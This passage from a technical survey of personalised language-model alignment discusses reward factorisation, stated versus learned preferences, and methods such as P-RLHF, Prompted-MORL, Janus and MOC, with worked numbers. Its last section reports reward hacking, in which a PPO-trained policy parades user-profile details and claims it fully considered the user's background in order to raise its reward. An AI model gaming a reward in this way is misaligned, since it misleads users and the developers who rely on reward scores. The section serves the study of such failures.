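where m is the number of raters, n the number of comparisons from each, and g a constant that depends on the required confidence. V_within is how much the loss varies between one person's comparisons, and V_between is how much the average loss varies between people. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters shrinks only the first term. If the two variances are equal, 10,000 comparisons from 10,000 people give a bound about seven times tighter than 100 comparisons from each of 100 people. One comparison reveals very little about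 a rater's own weights, so nobody would go quite that far, but a developer with money for more labels should usually spend it on more people.

Having many users is not enough to learn the base rewards if their preferences vary too little. Suppose every user dislikes chattiness exactly as much as they like brevity, so that all their weights are multiples of (1, −1). Their choices then depend only on φ₁ − φ₂. Adding the same amount to both base rewards would not change any user's choices, so no amount of data could determine the two separately. Scores would then be unreliable for a new user who likes answers both short and chatty.

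Kang (2026) turns this intuition into a theorem in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*. Together, the users' weights must span every direction in the base rewards that could change which answer is best for someone. This is guaranteed if the matrix E[w wᵀ], the average over users of the outer product of each user's weight vector with itself, has full rank. In the example, this matrix has rank one.

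Kang measures performance by regret, the reward a user loses when the system's top-ranked answer isn't the best one for her. If the diversity condition holds, a system that acts on its current best estimate keeps its total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. Without the condition, any learner in a broad class can face users for whom total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the condition is both necessary and sufficient for bounded regret.

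The theorem assumes that rewards are weighted sums, that each user's best answer beats the runner-up by some minimum margin, and that the set of users is finite and fixed. Because the set is fixed, the theorem doesn't strictly cover new users. Kang's simulation ran for 400,000 rounds with ten users, far more than the fifteen choices made by a volunteer.

There may not be much to learn about individual users in real populations. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal remainder, and fits them to PRISM and to Community Alignment, another large collection of real people's choices. On Community Alignment, deleting every personal remainder changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For new users, learning from 5 to 50 of their choices never improved on using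 the shared part alone, and learning from five made predictions about 1.2 points worse.

Their method recovered individual preferences that they had planted in the data, so it would probably have found strong ones. But it used the frozen internal features of an existing reward model, and the planted preferences were directions in those features. Barreto and colleagues' failed attempt to refit an ordinary reward model suggests another explanation, that pooled training had discarded the individual differences. The two explanations call for different remedies, and these results don't show which is right.

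### What relying on choices costs

A user with no history has no weights. Kim and Kim concede that supplying comparisons can be a burden and may feel unnecessary to the user. Asking better questions reduces the number needed, and *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a reward model to be a starting point that can be adapted to a new user with a few comparisons. Until those comparisons arrive, the system can fall back on an average user. This is a reasonable fallback, since in Eldagla and colleagues' tests the shared part alone beat the original reward model by 2.9 points on unseen users, but it gives everyone the same score, which personalisation was meant to replace. Poddar and colleagues hope to infer preferences from ordinary conversation instead of a survey, which would spare users the extra work, though the system would still have to wait for those conversations.

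A more lasting drawback is that Mina can't read or edit a list of weights. The individual numbers have no fixed meaning. Doubling a base reward and halving everyone's weight on it leaves every score unchanged, and so does mixing the base rewards in more complicated ways and adjusting the weights to match. Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4 the answers at either end of each learned dimension, and it suggested labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". But their simulated users had been built from exactly such traits. On real data, Eldagla and colleagues found that the apparent match between a reward direction and a named concept depended heavily on which model had written the examples of that concept.

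Shen and colleagues avoid the problem by naming the criteria first. They fine-tune a small add-on to a model for each of 16 to 29 qualities, infer a user's weights on those qualities from 10 to 100 choices, and blend the add-ons in proportion. A user with no history gets an equal blend. After 100 choices from each simulated user, the personal blend beat the equal one in 91.7% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. The method also gives a range for each weight, so a developer can see how uncertain it is. In principle, Mina could adjust these weights by hand. But the system can represent only the qualities its designers thought of, so it loses part of the advantage of learning from choices.

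Weights and embeddings, unlike a preference prompt, are tied to the model that produced them. This remaining objection is weaker than it looks, because that model is the reward model and not the policy. In the volunteer test, a reward model with half a billion parameters chose among answers by GPT-4o, whose own weights the researchers couldn't change. A developer who replaces the reward model can also keep each user's original choices and refit the user's weights to them, which takes little computation. A policy trained to take an embedding as input, as in VPL, is harder to replace, because the new policy has to learn from scratch what the embeddings mean.

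## Why stated and learned preferences might work better together

Mina's written preferences leave out whatever she doesn't think to mention, and the system can learn her preferences only after she has made some choices. These limitations alone don't show that a system using both kinds of preference would beat one using only the better of the two. There are several separate arguments that it would, and an experiment that supports one is often irrelevant to the others.

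### Separating one user's comparisons from another's

A preference prompt can act as a label on the training data. Suppose the earlier 70/30 split now has Tom's taste for long answers in the majority. Without such labels, the pooled reward gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 in favour of the long answer. If the starting model writes the two answers equally often and β, the penalty weight, is 0.5, the formula for the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the long answer by exp(0.85 / 0.5), or about 5.4. The trained model then gives everyone the long answer 84% of the time, so Mina gets the answer she wants 16% of the time. Training has raised the majority's share from 70% to 84%, and a smaller β would raise it further, to more than 99.9% at β = 0.1.

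Suppose the reward model and the policy both receive a line naming the user's group before each question, and people choose against their group's taste 5% of the time. The gap within each group becomes ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94, and each group gets its preferred answer 99.7% of the time, with no extra comparisons needed. The same 5% rate would lower the pooled model's figure only from 84% to 82%.

An arbitrary user number would separate the two groups just as well as a written description. The advantage of text is that descriptions can resemble one another, so what a model learns from one user can carry over to another. But the descriptions have to mention whatever the users disagree about. If Mina's and Tom's prompts give only their ages and countries, and neither age nor country predicts a taste for long answers, training effectively pools their comparisons again.

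*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measured how well different kinds of information about a person help a model predict that person's ratings, on tasks such as judging hate speech and moral questions. Demographic details helped little, except on a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was a strong clue. A model may also fail to use useful information it receives. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tries to fix this problem in reward models that read a user's past comparisons.

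Pooling does less damage in some real data than the example suggests. In *P-GenRM*, an ordinary reward model trained on pooled choices predicted 63.3% of choices on PRISM, against 58.3% for VPL and about 57% for two other personalised reward models. With a written persona added, the ordinary model scored 62.8%. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, the persona raised accuracy from 67.2% to 69.8%, with a standard error of about two points on each figure. The ordinary model was trained on these datasets before the researchers filtered them for strongly personal preferences, which may have helped it. Still, knowing who made each comparison evidently does not guarantee better predictions.

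### What words and choices each leave out

Mina can write down a wish about a situation that no comparison has covered, for example that she wants full detail whenever she asks about her medication. Her choices can show that she dislikes a curt tone, which she has never mentioned. Economists combine real choices with answers to hypothetical questions for a related reason. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) explains that real choices show what people do, but unobserved factors can affect both the choice and the situation in which someone makes it. Hypothetical questions let a researcher vary the options freely and ask about policies that don't exist yet. The parallel is loose because "stated" in that literature refers to answers to hypothetical choices, not free text.

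*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares how well people's written descriptions and their choices reveal their preferences. Its 267 participants made 13 choices between gambles and wrote a description of their preferences for an AI agent to use. Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted each person's choices between further gambles. It was right 65% of the time with no information about the person, 71% with the written description, and 74% with the 13 choices. Two choices were enough to match the description, provided they weren't easy ones. But the better source varied from person to person. Choices gave better predictions for 46% of people and descriptions for 28%, with a tie for the rest.

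These figures also give a rough idea of how much a combination could gain. Predictions from choices and predictions from descriptions differed in 25% of cases, and since each gamble offered two options, exactly one prediction was right each time. Given average accuracies of 74% for choices and 71% for descriptions, the predictions from choices must have been right in about 56% of the disagreements and those from descriptions in about 44%. A system that always knew which prediction to use would therefore reach 85% accuracy.

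When a person's written description conflicts with their choices, it is hard to know which to trust. Excluding ties, 56% of participants picked the agent that predicted them better, which is statistically no different from guessing. Models also differed. Given both the description and the choices, Claude followed the description in 67% of conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Descriptions were wrong slightly more often than right in Claude's conflicts, so a model that favours them this heavily needs to be good at recognising when they are right, or the combination will do worse than the choices alone.

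The problem may be how people describe their preferences, rather than a limit of text itself. When Claude wrote a description from a participant's 13 choices, predictions based on it were right 73% of the time, about as often as predictions based on the choices themselves. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own. If a model can put nearly everything that choices reveal into a preference summary, a system may need the choices only to write that summary. The choice of model matters, though, since descriptions by GPT-5.4 did no better than the participants' own.

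Sorensen and colleagues found a larger loss in the same step when they had Gemini 1.5 Pro turn each person's past ratings into a short profile of that person's values. They then trained a smaller model to predict further ratings from either the profile or the past ratings, and measured the information in each by how much it improved predictions for people outside the training data. On each of four large datasets, the profile kept more than 70% of the information in the ratings, so the ratings still contained some information that the profile left out. Profiles and demographic details together generally predicted best, which suggests that descriptions from different sources can complement each other.

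A small test in *P-GenRM* is more relevant to chatbot answers. OpenAI's o3 judged which of two answers a PRISM participant had preferred, and the researchers varied the information they gave it about that participant.

| Information about the user | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 62.42 |
| Self-description | 63.22 |
| Demographics | 63.34 |
| User's own weights on qualities such as fluency | 63.63 |
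| Persona inferred by the model | 64.02 |
| User's own instructions on style | 64.24 |
| Persona, style instructions and weights together | 66.17 |

Separately, the persona adds 1.6 points, the style instructions add 1.8 and the weights add 1.2. Together they add about 3.8, compared with the 4.6 expected if they didn't overlap. Inferred and stated preferences therefore seem to overlap only partly, though the test used 15% of the data and differences of a point or so could easily be noise.

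### Carrying out a stated wish

A complete and accurate prompt won't help Mina much if the model follows it badly. In *POPI*, Chen and colleagues split a personalised system's training loss into one part that depends on how informative the preference summary is and another that depends on how well the answering model uses it. Training on comparisons in which the chosen answer fits the stated preference is meant to reduce the second part.

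In the earlier invented example, a reward that ignored Mina's line lowered the chance of a short answer from 90% to 55%. If the reward model instead takes her line as input and scores the short answer two points higher, the same training raises the chance from 90% to 98.5%.

P-GenRM's reward model shows a similar gain in judging answers. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write a persona and scoring criteria from a user's past choices, then use them to score new answers. Prompting alone gave 58.3% accuracy on PRISM, and training the same model for this task raised it to 65.3%. Part of the training reward depended on how well the model's reasoning covered preferences that users had stated or that a model had generated for them. Users' stated preferences thus helped train the model to interpret choices, but new users didn't have to state any. Removing this part of the reward lowered accuracy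 by about a point, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

The gain from training shrinks quickly as models get better at following prompts. If Mina's line already produces a short answer 99% of the time, the two-point reward raises that only to 99.9%. Training should therefore matter most for small models and for preferences that are hard to apply. Models can also learn to follow preference prompts better from comparisons made by hired labellers or simulated users, so the feedback doesn't have to come from the person who will benefit.

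Training can also do lasting damage, whereas deleting a prompt removes its effects. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned reward models on individual users' preferences and found that scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. The losses appeared for the two datasets where users disagreed most, and hardly at all for the third.

### Users the model has never met

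If a model identifies users only by number, it has learned nothing about the number given to someone who joins after training. A written description of the new user's preferences avoids this problem because the model can draw on what it learned from other users' descriptions. For example, if it has learned from users who want short technical answers and from others who want chatty beginner-level answers, it has some basis for giving short beginner-level answers to a new user who asks for them.

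*Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (2024) follows this approach. It trains a family of models called Janus on instructions paired with many different system messages, each describing what some user might value. The models adapted to descriptions that weren't in the training data, without being trained on each individual user. Similarly, the model in Sorensen and colleagues' experiments learned from half of the people and made predictions for the other half.

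This shifts the difficulty to writing the text. The Janus research leaves open how to infer a user's preferences from past conversations and put them into a suitable system message. VPL and PReF can also serve a new user without such text, once that user has made a handful of choices. Text has the greatest advantage before the user has made those choices, and the advantage depends on the new description being reasonably close to ones the model has learned from.

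### P-RLHF, a model with both inputs

The P-RLHF system in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) draws on all of these arguments. It gives one language model the user's own text and a learned embedding, and trains the embedding and the model together.

They start from a lemma about ordinary reward models. Suppose n_A people preferred answer A to answer B on some question and n_B preferred B, and let s be the difference between the two scores. The loss from these comparisons is

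−n_A × log sigmoid(s) − n_B × log sigmoid(−s)

Setting its derivative to zero gives

sigmoid(s) = n_A / (n_A + n_B)

so the fitted probability that a user prefers A is simply A's share of the votes. The lemma assumes that the reward model can fit every pair in the data exactly. A second lemma shows that the result is always further from the minority than from the majority. In the 70/30 example, the model predicts a 70% chance of choosing the long answer for everyone, which is 30 points off for Tom and 70 points off for Mina.

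Li and colleagues call this majority voting, which is slightly misleading. The reward model reproduces the vote shares, and the majority gains its extra advantage when the policy trains against those scores with a small β. With more than two possible answers, the majority's favourite may not win. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that pooled training follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how it fares against all the others. If 60% of users rank answers short, medium, long and 40% rank them medium, long, short, the medium answer gets the highest Borda score, although most users prefer the short one.

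P-RLHF's user model has two parts, and the system places both before the question. The first is text, such as demographic details or a description of the user's preferences, which the language model processes like any other text. The second is a user embedding, a few extra "tokens" (ten in the main experiments) that don't correspond to words and whose values are learned entirely in training.

Li and colleagues tried two designs for the embedding. In the individual design, each user has a shared embedding plus a personal offset. In the cluster design, a user's embedding is a weighted mixture of K shared ones. This leaves fewer numbers to learn per user and works like the weighted sums in reward factorisation. For a new user, the model uses a generic embedding and any text she supplies.

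Training uses a personalised version of DPO with a two-part loss:

loss = −α × log sigmoid(m(text, user)) − (1 − α) × log sigmoid(m(text, generic))

Here m is the DPO margin, the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The first part calculates m with the user's own embedding, and the second with the generic one. Both parts include the text. The second part makes the model usable for new users. The weight α sets the balance between the two parts and was 0.5 in the main experiments. With α at 1, accuracy for known users rose slightly, but accuracy for new users fluctuated widely during training.

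### What the three P-RLHF experiments found

The first experiment used Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. Li and colleagues took the ten people who had labelled the most pairs and replaced their real choices, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. The model received no text about these people. Ordinary DPO predicted 74.8% of the majority's choices and 25.1% of the minority's, consistent with the lemma, while P-RLHF predicted 89.3% and 94.4%. Both methods scored about 55% for people outside the ten, so the learned embeddings did not help with new users.

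P-RLHF produced empty summaries for the three people who preferred short ones. Li and colleagues count this as ideal behaviour, since an empty summary is the shortest possible and the training data contained none. The result does show that the model learned to favour shorter summaries for these people. But Mina wants a short answer about sleep, not an empty one. A model could not have learned where to stop from her choices between short and long answers, whereas she could have told it in a few words.

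The second experiment used P-SOUPS, a dataset in which GPT-4 had compared answers according to six one-line preferences, such as "concise and to the point". Li and colleagues treated each preference as one user with 8,000 to 9,400 comparisons. They trained Tulu, a model with seven billion parameters, on these comparisons without showing it the preferences in words. GPT-4 then used each user's true preference to judge the model's answers to 50 new instructions. The trained model won 90.9% of comparisons against a model trained with ordinary DPO. It also won 70.24% against the original Tulu with the true preference in its prompt, whose performance Li and colleagues had regarded as the best they could aim for.

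| User's true preference | Win rate of choices over the true prompt (%) |
|---|---|
| Easy enough for a schoolchild | 73.47 |
| Only a specialist could follow | 74.42 |
| Concise | 90.48 |
| Very informative | 48.00 |
| Friendly and funny | 59.09 |
| Unfriendly | 76.00 |

The 70.24% is better evidence that training helps a model carry out a stated preference than that users' choices reveal unstated ones. The simulated users had no preferences beyond the line given to the prompted model, so their choices could add little to it except GPT-4's own reading of it. The trained model had thousands of examples of how to follow that line, labelled by the same model that later judged it, while the prompted model had no such training. The experiment did not include a model trained on the same comparisons with the preference in its prompt, which would have tested the two methods together.

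The third experiment tests a combination, using real people's choices from PRISM. Li and colleagues trained several versions of Llama 3 8B on these choices. The ordinary DPO version's only information about each user was text giving their demographic details and stated preferences. Another version had only the embedding, and the rest had both the text and the embedding. GPT-4o judged the answers in the role of the user, using a prompt that contained the user's profile, stated preferences, feedback and some other choices. The test covered 76 conversation turns from 20 users, and a tie counted as a win for both sides.

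| Version | Win rate against text only (%) | Win rate against the answer the user had chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (ordinary DPO) | – | 42.11 |
| Choices only, 10 clusters | 51.32 | – |
| Both, 10 clusters | 61.84 | 61.84 |
| Both, 100 clusters | 65.79 | 60.52 |
| Both, individual embeddings | 64.47 | 60.52 |

In these figures, combining text and choices beats text alone, but using choices alone does not. However, the gap between 51.32% and 61.84% is eight turns out of 76. Even if every turn were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 points either way, and turns from the same user are not independent. By user, the choices-only version beat text for 11 of the 20, and the combined version with ten clusters did so for 12.

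The treatment of ties also makes the win rates harder to interpret. If GPT-4o judged a fifth of the comparisons to be ties, two equally good methods would each score 60%, so a 50% win rate would no longer indicate that the methods are equal.

Ten of the 20 users were also new to the model. The choices-only version had no information about them, because it had neither their text nor individual embeddings for them. That could by itself explain why it did worse than the combined version. The combined version had no data on these ten users' choices either, so any advantage it had over text alone for them must have come from the shared part of the embedding or from the different training. When Li and colleagues tested the choices-only version on a larger sample of 70 users, it won 65.38% of comparisons with text alone, as high a share as the combined versions won with 20 users. The comparison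 between choices alone and the combination is based on the smaller sample.

One of their sample answers raises the same doubt about where the gain comes from. A user who had asked for a model that was a friend and "a good listener" remarked that drinking alcohol is not a sin. The text-only model went on to suggest word games, while the combined model invited the user to say more. Both models had been given the user's stated preference as text, so the better answer may simply come from a model that follows instructions better.

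All three experiments used DPO, so they test preference-based training without a reinforcement-learning loop. Li and colleagues also describe a version in which the user model feeds a reward model. Dong and colleagues tested this version independently, identifying users by number and giving the model no text about them. On all three of their datasets, it had the highest average accuracy of the eight methods compared, up to 6% better than training a separate reward model for each user. It only partly protected the one user whose preferences conflicted with the majority's, and it couldn't handle new users without further work.

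One of those datasets used the same Reddit summaries, but with the real choices of five labellers. The labellers agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time, and nearly every method did about equally well, including the ordinary reward model. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, where the gain was more than 30 points, the researchers themselves had written the disagreements between people.

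## Training a model to follow stated preferences

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained a single policy to follow whichever combination of preferences its prompt contains. P-RLHF's second experiment later used the group's dataset but did not test a model trained this way.

The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) also favours combining prompts and training. It argues that prompts steer surface behaviour but cannot easily change how a model reasons. It therefore proposes using prompts for the immediate context and training for a user's lasting preferences, which Jang and colleagues leave in the prompt.

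### Prompted-MORL step by step

Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) trains a model for several rewards at once. Jang and colleagues wrote three pairs of opposed preferences: answers a schoolchild could follow or ones only a doctoral student in the field could, concise answers or very informative ones, and friendly, funny answers or unfriendly ones. Each simulated user takes one preference from each pair, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible users. Mina would be the one who wants simple, concise and friendly answers.

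The researchers needed a reward model that could score an answer against any of the six preferences. They used the language model Tulu-30B to generate pairs of answers to 10,000 instructions, with a preference in the prompt, and GPT-4 to choose the answer that fitted the preference better. A reward model trained on these pairs alone was less robust during PPO, so they added a neutral answer and a negative one for each instruction. They then trained the reward model on four comparisons per instruction: the better of the two fitting answers over the other, a fitting answer over the neutral one, a fitting answer over the negative one, and the neutral answer over the negative one.

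The policy was the smaller Tulu-7B. In each round of training, the system appends one of the eight combinations to an instruction and the policy writes an answer. The reward model scores that answer three times, each time with only one of the three preferences in its input. PPO then trains the policy on the average:

reward = (r(x, p₁, y) + r(x, p₂, y) + r(x, p₃, y)) / 3

Suppose a one-line answer to Mina's sleep question scores 2.0 for simplicity, 3.0 for brevity and −0.8 for friendliness, an average of 1.4. A warmer, two-sentence answer scores 2.0, 1.9 and 1.5, an average of 1.8, so the policy learns to favour it. If the prompt asked for very informative answers instead of brief ones, both answers would lose most of the points they earned for brevity. Because the reward depends on the prompt, training doesn't work against Mina's stated preferences, as it can when all users share one reward.

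Querying one reward model three times worked better than using separate reward models. Jang and colleagues suspect that this is because the separate models' scores were on different scales. If one model's scores span ten points and another's span two, the first model dominates the average. Even on a common scale, averaging lets the policy make up for ignoring one preference by doing very well on the other two. For example, scores of 4, 4 and −2 have the same average as three scores of 2.

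### Merging separately trained models

The same paper proposes a rival method, which gave it its title. Instead of training one policy on all the combinations, Jang and colleagues trained six, each with PPO and a reward model for a single preference. To serve Mina, the system takes the "simple", "concise" and "friendly" policies and averages their weights:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃, where w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

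If a weight was 0.50 in the original Tulu and became 0.56, 0.47 and 0.50 in the three policies, merging them with equal shares gives 0.51. Merging this way shrinks each policy's changes to a third of their size, and changes in opposite directions partly cancel. Averaging the weights does not necessarily average the behaviour, but earlier research had found that merging models like this can combine their abilities.

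Merging becomes less compute-intensive than training on every combination as the number of preferences grows. With d pairs of opposed preferences, merging requires training 2d policies, while the alternative must cover 2^d combinations. Three pairs give 6 policies and 8 combinations, but ten pairs give 20 and 1,024. Merging also requires only one new policy for each added preference.

That argument assumes that a prompted policy must be trained on every combination of preferences. A policy that has learned what "concise" and "friendly" mean may be able to follow combinations that weren't in its training, in which case the amount of training needed grows much more slowly. Merging requires the developer to store a set of weights for every preference and combine them for every user. It also covers only the preferences on the developer's list. Mina can write in a prompt that she wants full detail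 about her medication, but no average of the six policies would express that preference.

### What GPT-4 and the crowdworkers preferred

Jang and colleagues tested six methods on 50 open-ended questions, from which they had removed wording that implied a preference. GPT-4 judged the answers to all 50 questions for each of the eight simulated users, and 24 crowdworkers together judged the answers to 30 questions per user.

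The judges compared two answers on each of the three preferences separately, and the researchers then added up the verdicts, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. Suppose two models answer "Explain sarcoidosis to me" for Mina. If model A's answer is simpler (1), equally concise (0) and friendlier (1), the sum is 2 and A wins the question. If B's answer were friendlier instead, the sum would be 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, a tie. A sum of 1 counts the same as a sum of 3.

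The final win rate excludes ties. When crowdworkers compared Prompted-MORL with prompting alone, Prompted-MORL won 99 questions and lost 77, so its win rate was 99 / (99 + 77) = 56.25%. The table shows each method's average win rate (%) against the other five.

| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-7B without preferences | 44.04 | 42.36 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.57 | 46.71 |
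| Preferences in the prompt, no further training | 51.68 | 44.74 |
| Supervised training with preference prompts | 52.99 | 52.20 |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.49 | 58.70 |
| Merged policies | 55.23 | 55.29 |

Prompted-MORL's average win rate among crowdworkers was 14 points higher than that of prompting alone, but the averages include wins against weaker opponents. In the direct comparison, Prompted-MORL won 56.25% of the time, with a margin of error of about seven points, so its lead could be chance. With GPT-4 as the judge, it led by only 168 wins to 162 (50.91%). GPT-4 preferred the merged policies to Prompted-MORL 53.04% of the time, whereas the crowdworkers preferred Prompted-MORL 56.21% of the time, and neither lead is large enough to show which method is better.

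It is even less clear that reinforcement learning caused the improvement. The supervised method imitated the answers that GPT-4 had picked, with the matching preference in the prompt. In the paper's main table, Prompted-MORL beats the supervised method 56.52% to 43.48% among crowdworkers, but the counts in the appendix are 94 wins to 93. The figures for the merged policies also differ: they beat prompting 62.50% of the time in the main table and 55.1% by the appendix counts. Jang and colleagues also used the 50 test questions to choose which saved version of each policy to evaluate, an advantage that a model without further training could not have.

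A better argument for training comes from a test of general helpfulness, in which GPT-4 judged which answer was better overall without considering any user's preferences. Ordinary RLHF did best, as expected, since it is trained for this. Prompted-MORL and the merged policies stayed close to the original Tulu, so they missed the gain in helpfulness that ordinary RLHF brings. Prompting alone did significantly worse than the other methods. Half the simulated users wanted unfriendly answers, which makes some loss unavoidable for the trained models as well as the prompted one. Giving three instructions at once to an untrained 7B model evidently damaged its answers, and training mostly prevented this.

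Finally, the researchers added two styles, sassy and sarcastic, which raised the number of combinations to 16. They retrained Prompted-MORL on all of them but trained only two new policies for merging. GPT-4 preferred the merged policies in 59.06% of the comparisons that weren't ties, a larger lead than before. Crowdworkers did not take part in this round, and the scoring did not cover accuracy. The merged model for simple, concise and sassy answers, when asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, wrongly answered that it was neither because it was a plant.

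### Thousands of system messages

Six preferences are too few to show whether a model can learn to follow preference prompts in general. The Janus models from *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* learned from 197,000 different system messages. The researchers had noticed that open models, unlike commercial ones, followed unusual system messages poorly. They suspected this was because developers had trained the open models with one generic message such as "You are a helpful assistant".

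The training data covers four broad dimensions of preference (style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness), divided into 18 narrower ones with 107 example values. GPT-4 Turbo used these examples to write new sets of values suited to each of 66,000 instructions, three per instruction. It then turned each set into a system message and wrote an answer to match. For a question about comparing two strings in Python, one message describes a mentor who goes straight to the code, assumes basic knowledge and shows several solutions.

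The main Janus model is Mistral 7B with supervised training on these messages and answers, and no reinforcement learning. Two other versions are trained on preference pairs with direct methods, DPO and the related ORPO. In each pair, the chosen answer was written for the system message in the prompt, and the rejected answer was written for another message about the same instruction. Both answers are good, so they can be told apart only by how well they fit the message. The researchers also trained a reward model on these pairs, but used it only to pick the best of 64 answers, not to train a policy.

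In the test, every model in the table received the same 921 new system messages, and GPT-4 Turbo scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, prompted | 3.93 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, prompted | 4.10 |
| Janus, supervised training on a third of the data | 4.14 |
| Janus, supervised training on all the data | 4.17 |
| Janus, a third of the data, then DPO | 4.24 |
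| The same with best-of-64 sampling | 4.31 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 4.35 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, prompted | 4.39 |

Supervised training therefore put Janus 0.24 points above the prompted baseline, and its DPO version gained 0.31. Human judges also favoured Janus, rating its answer better than Mistral Instruct's, or both answers good, in 75.2% of comparisons. But a prompted model ten times the size did better than Janus, which fits the expectation that this kind of training matters most for small models. GPT-4 Turbo had also written the answers that Janus learned to imitate, so it may have favoured Janus's answers when judging.

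Mistral Instruct differs from Janus in more than the system messages, because its developer trained it on other data. Training the same base model in three ways gives a cleaner comparison. The model scored 3.88 when trained on generally helpful answers, 4.01 when trained on the tailored answers without the system messages, and 4.17 when trained on the tailored answers with the messages. A little under half of the improvement came from the answers themselves, and the rest came from showing the model which preferences each answer was meant to satisfy.

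Janus gained personalisation without losing general helpfulness, unlike the models in *Personalized Soups*. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of helpfulness that adjusts for the length of answers, Janus won 26.9% of comparisons, while Mistral Instruct won 17.1%. The adjustment matters because Janus had learned to write longer answers than Mistral Instruct or GPT-4 Turbo, which Mina would have to correct with her own line.

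None of the 921 messages used to test Janus appeared in its training data, and each described several values at once. A developer who trains on varied text evidently doesn't need to cover every combination of values, so training on combinations may not become too expensive.

### Preferences as numbers

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which puts a numerical weight for each quality in the prompt before the question, such as 0.7 for humour and 0.3 for helpfulness. The weights add up to one and specify the balance more precisely than a sentence such as "be fairly funny but mostly helpful". The researchers trained Llama 2 7B with PPO on eleven pairs of weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1.

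Multiplying each reward by its weight and training on the sum is the simplest method, but the policy may then chase whichever reward is easiest to raise. MOC adds a penalty when the rewards stray too far from the weights:

maximise c₁ × Σ_k p_k J_k − c₂ × max(0, MSE(R, p) − 0.1)

Here p_k is the weight on quality k, J_k is the usual PPO objective for that quality, and R is the list of average rewards, rescaled to roughly the same range as the weights. MSE is the mean squared difference between R and the weights p. The training procedure repeatedly recalculates c₁ and c₂ to find updates that improve both parts of the objective.

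Suppose the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 and the average rewards are 0.8 and 0.4. Each reward is off by 0.1, so the mean squared difference is 0.01 and there is no penalty. If the rewards rise to 1.3 and 0.9, each is off by 0.6, the mean squared difference is 0.36 and the penalty term is 0.26. The penalty applies even though the answers are now both funnier and more helpful. The first half of the objective has the opposite effect. He and colleagues accept this conflict because they want to control the balance, and they stress that a higher reward isn't always a better result.

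They measured control by checking whether the balance of rewards moved in step with the weights, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the order is perfect. MOC and a method that trains a separate model for each set of weights both scored 1.00 on the two pairs of qualities tested, while merging models trained on single rewards scored 0.98. MOC had a clearer advantage in the quality of its trade-offs, which they measured by hypervolume. If each setting's two average rewards are plotted as a point, hypervolume is the area of all the reward combinations that at least one setting matches or beats. MOC averaged 12.2, against 7.9 for the separate models and 7.5 for merging, though the separate models covered only five sets of weights.

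The most relevant comparison is with RiC, which also puts numbers in the prompt but uses supervised training. RiC had a hypervolume of 8.0 and an average correlation of 0.85, so reinforcement learning seems to help here. Both methods lost much of their control with three qualities at once, as the correlation fell to 0.66 for MOC and 0.33 for RiC. Removing the penalty from a version of MOC built on Qwen2.5 7B lowered its correlation from 0.96 to 0.56 and its hypervolume from 10.9 to 6.3, so the penalty improved the rewards as well as the control.

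He and colleagues show how the original Llama 2 behaves, but they didn't give an untrained model the same preferences in words. That is the most important baseline here, and without it the gain over a preference prompt is unknown. All the scores also come from reward models, without human judges. One sample question is how to get close to a crocodile without being bitten. The model suggests approaching slowly or distracting the animal with food when all the weight is on helpfulness, and recommends a really big hat when all the weight is on humour.

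MOC also handled weights it had not seen in training, but these all lay between weights it had seen. Users can't use weights to ask for a quality that has no reward model, such as a gentle tone. Mina may also not know how funny a reply with a humour weight of 0.7 would be. He and colleagues suggest adding a small component to translate ordinary language into weights, but this would bring back some of the vagueness that the numbers removed.

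### Personalisation for show

A policy trained to tailor its answers to a user profile can learn to make its use of the profile conspicuous. Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, encountered this problem when they trained a model with PPO and an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. The policy's prompt contained the question and the user profile. In one example, a research manager visiting a robotics exhibition in Shanghai asks for hotel restaurants with healthy light meals. The answer addresses her by name, mentions her Tesla, compares the atmosphere to the precision of servo motors, and ends by saying that it has taken her background and habits fully into account.

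Such a note raised the reward sharply but barely improved the answer. This is reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to measure. Compliance with Mina's line would be hard to fake, because a reward model can easily detect whether an answer is short. Faking is easier with a long profile, because mentioning a fact about the user looks much like using it.

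Zhu and colleagues changed both the reward and the training. Their reward model is a language model that first writes a critique and then gives three scores from −5 to 5, which combine as follows:

score = 0.35 × helpfulness + 0.40 × personalisation + 0.25 × naturalness

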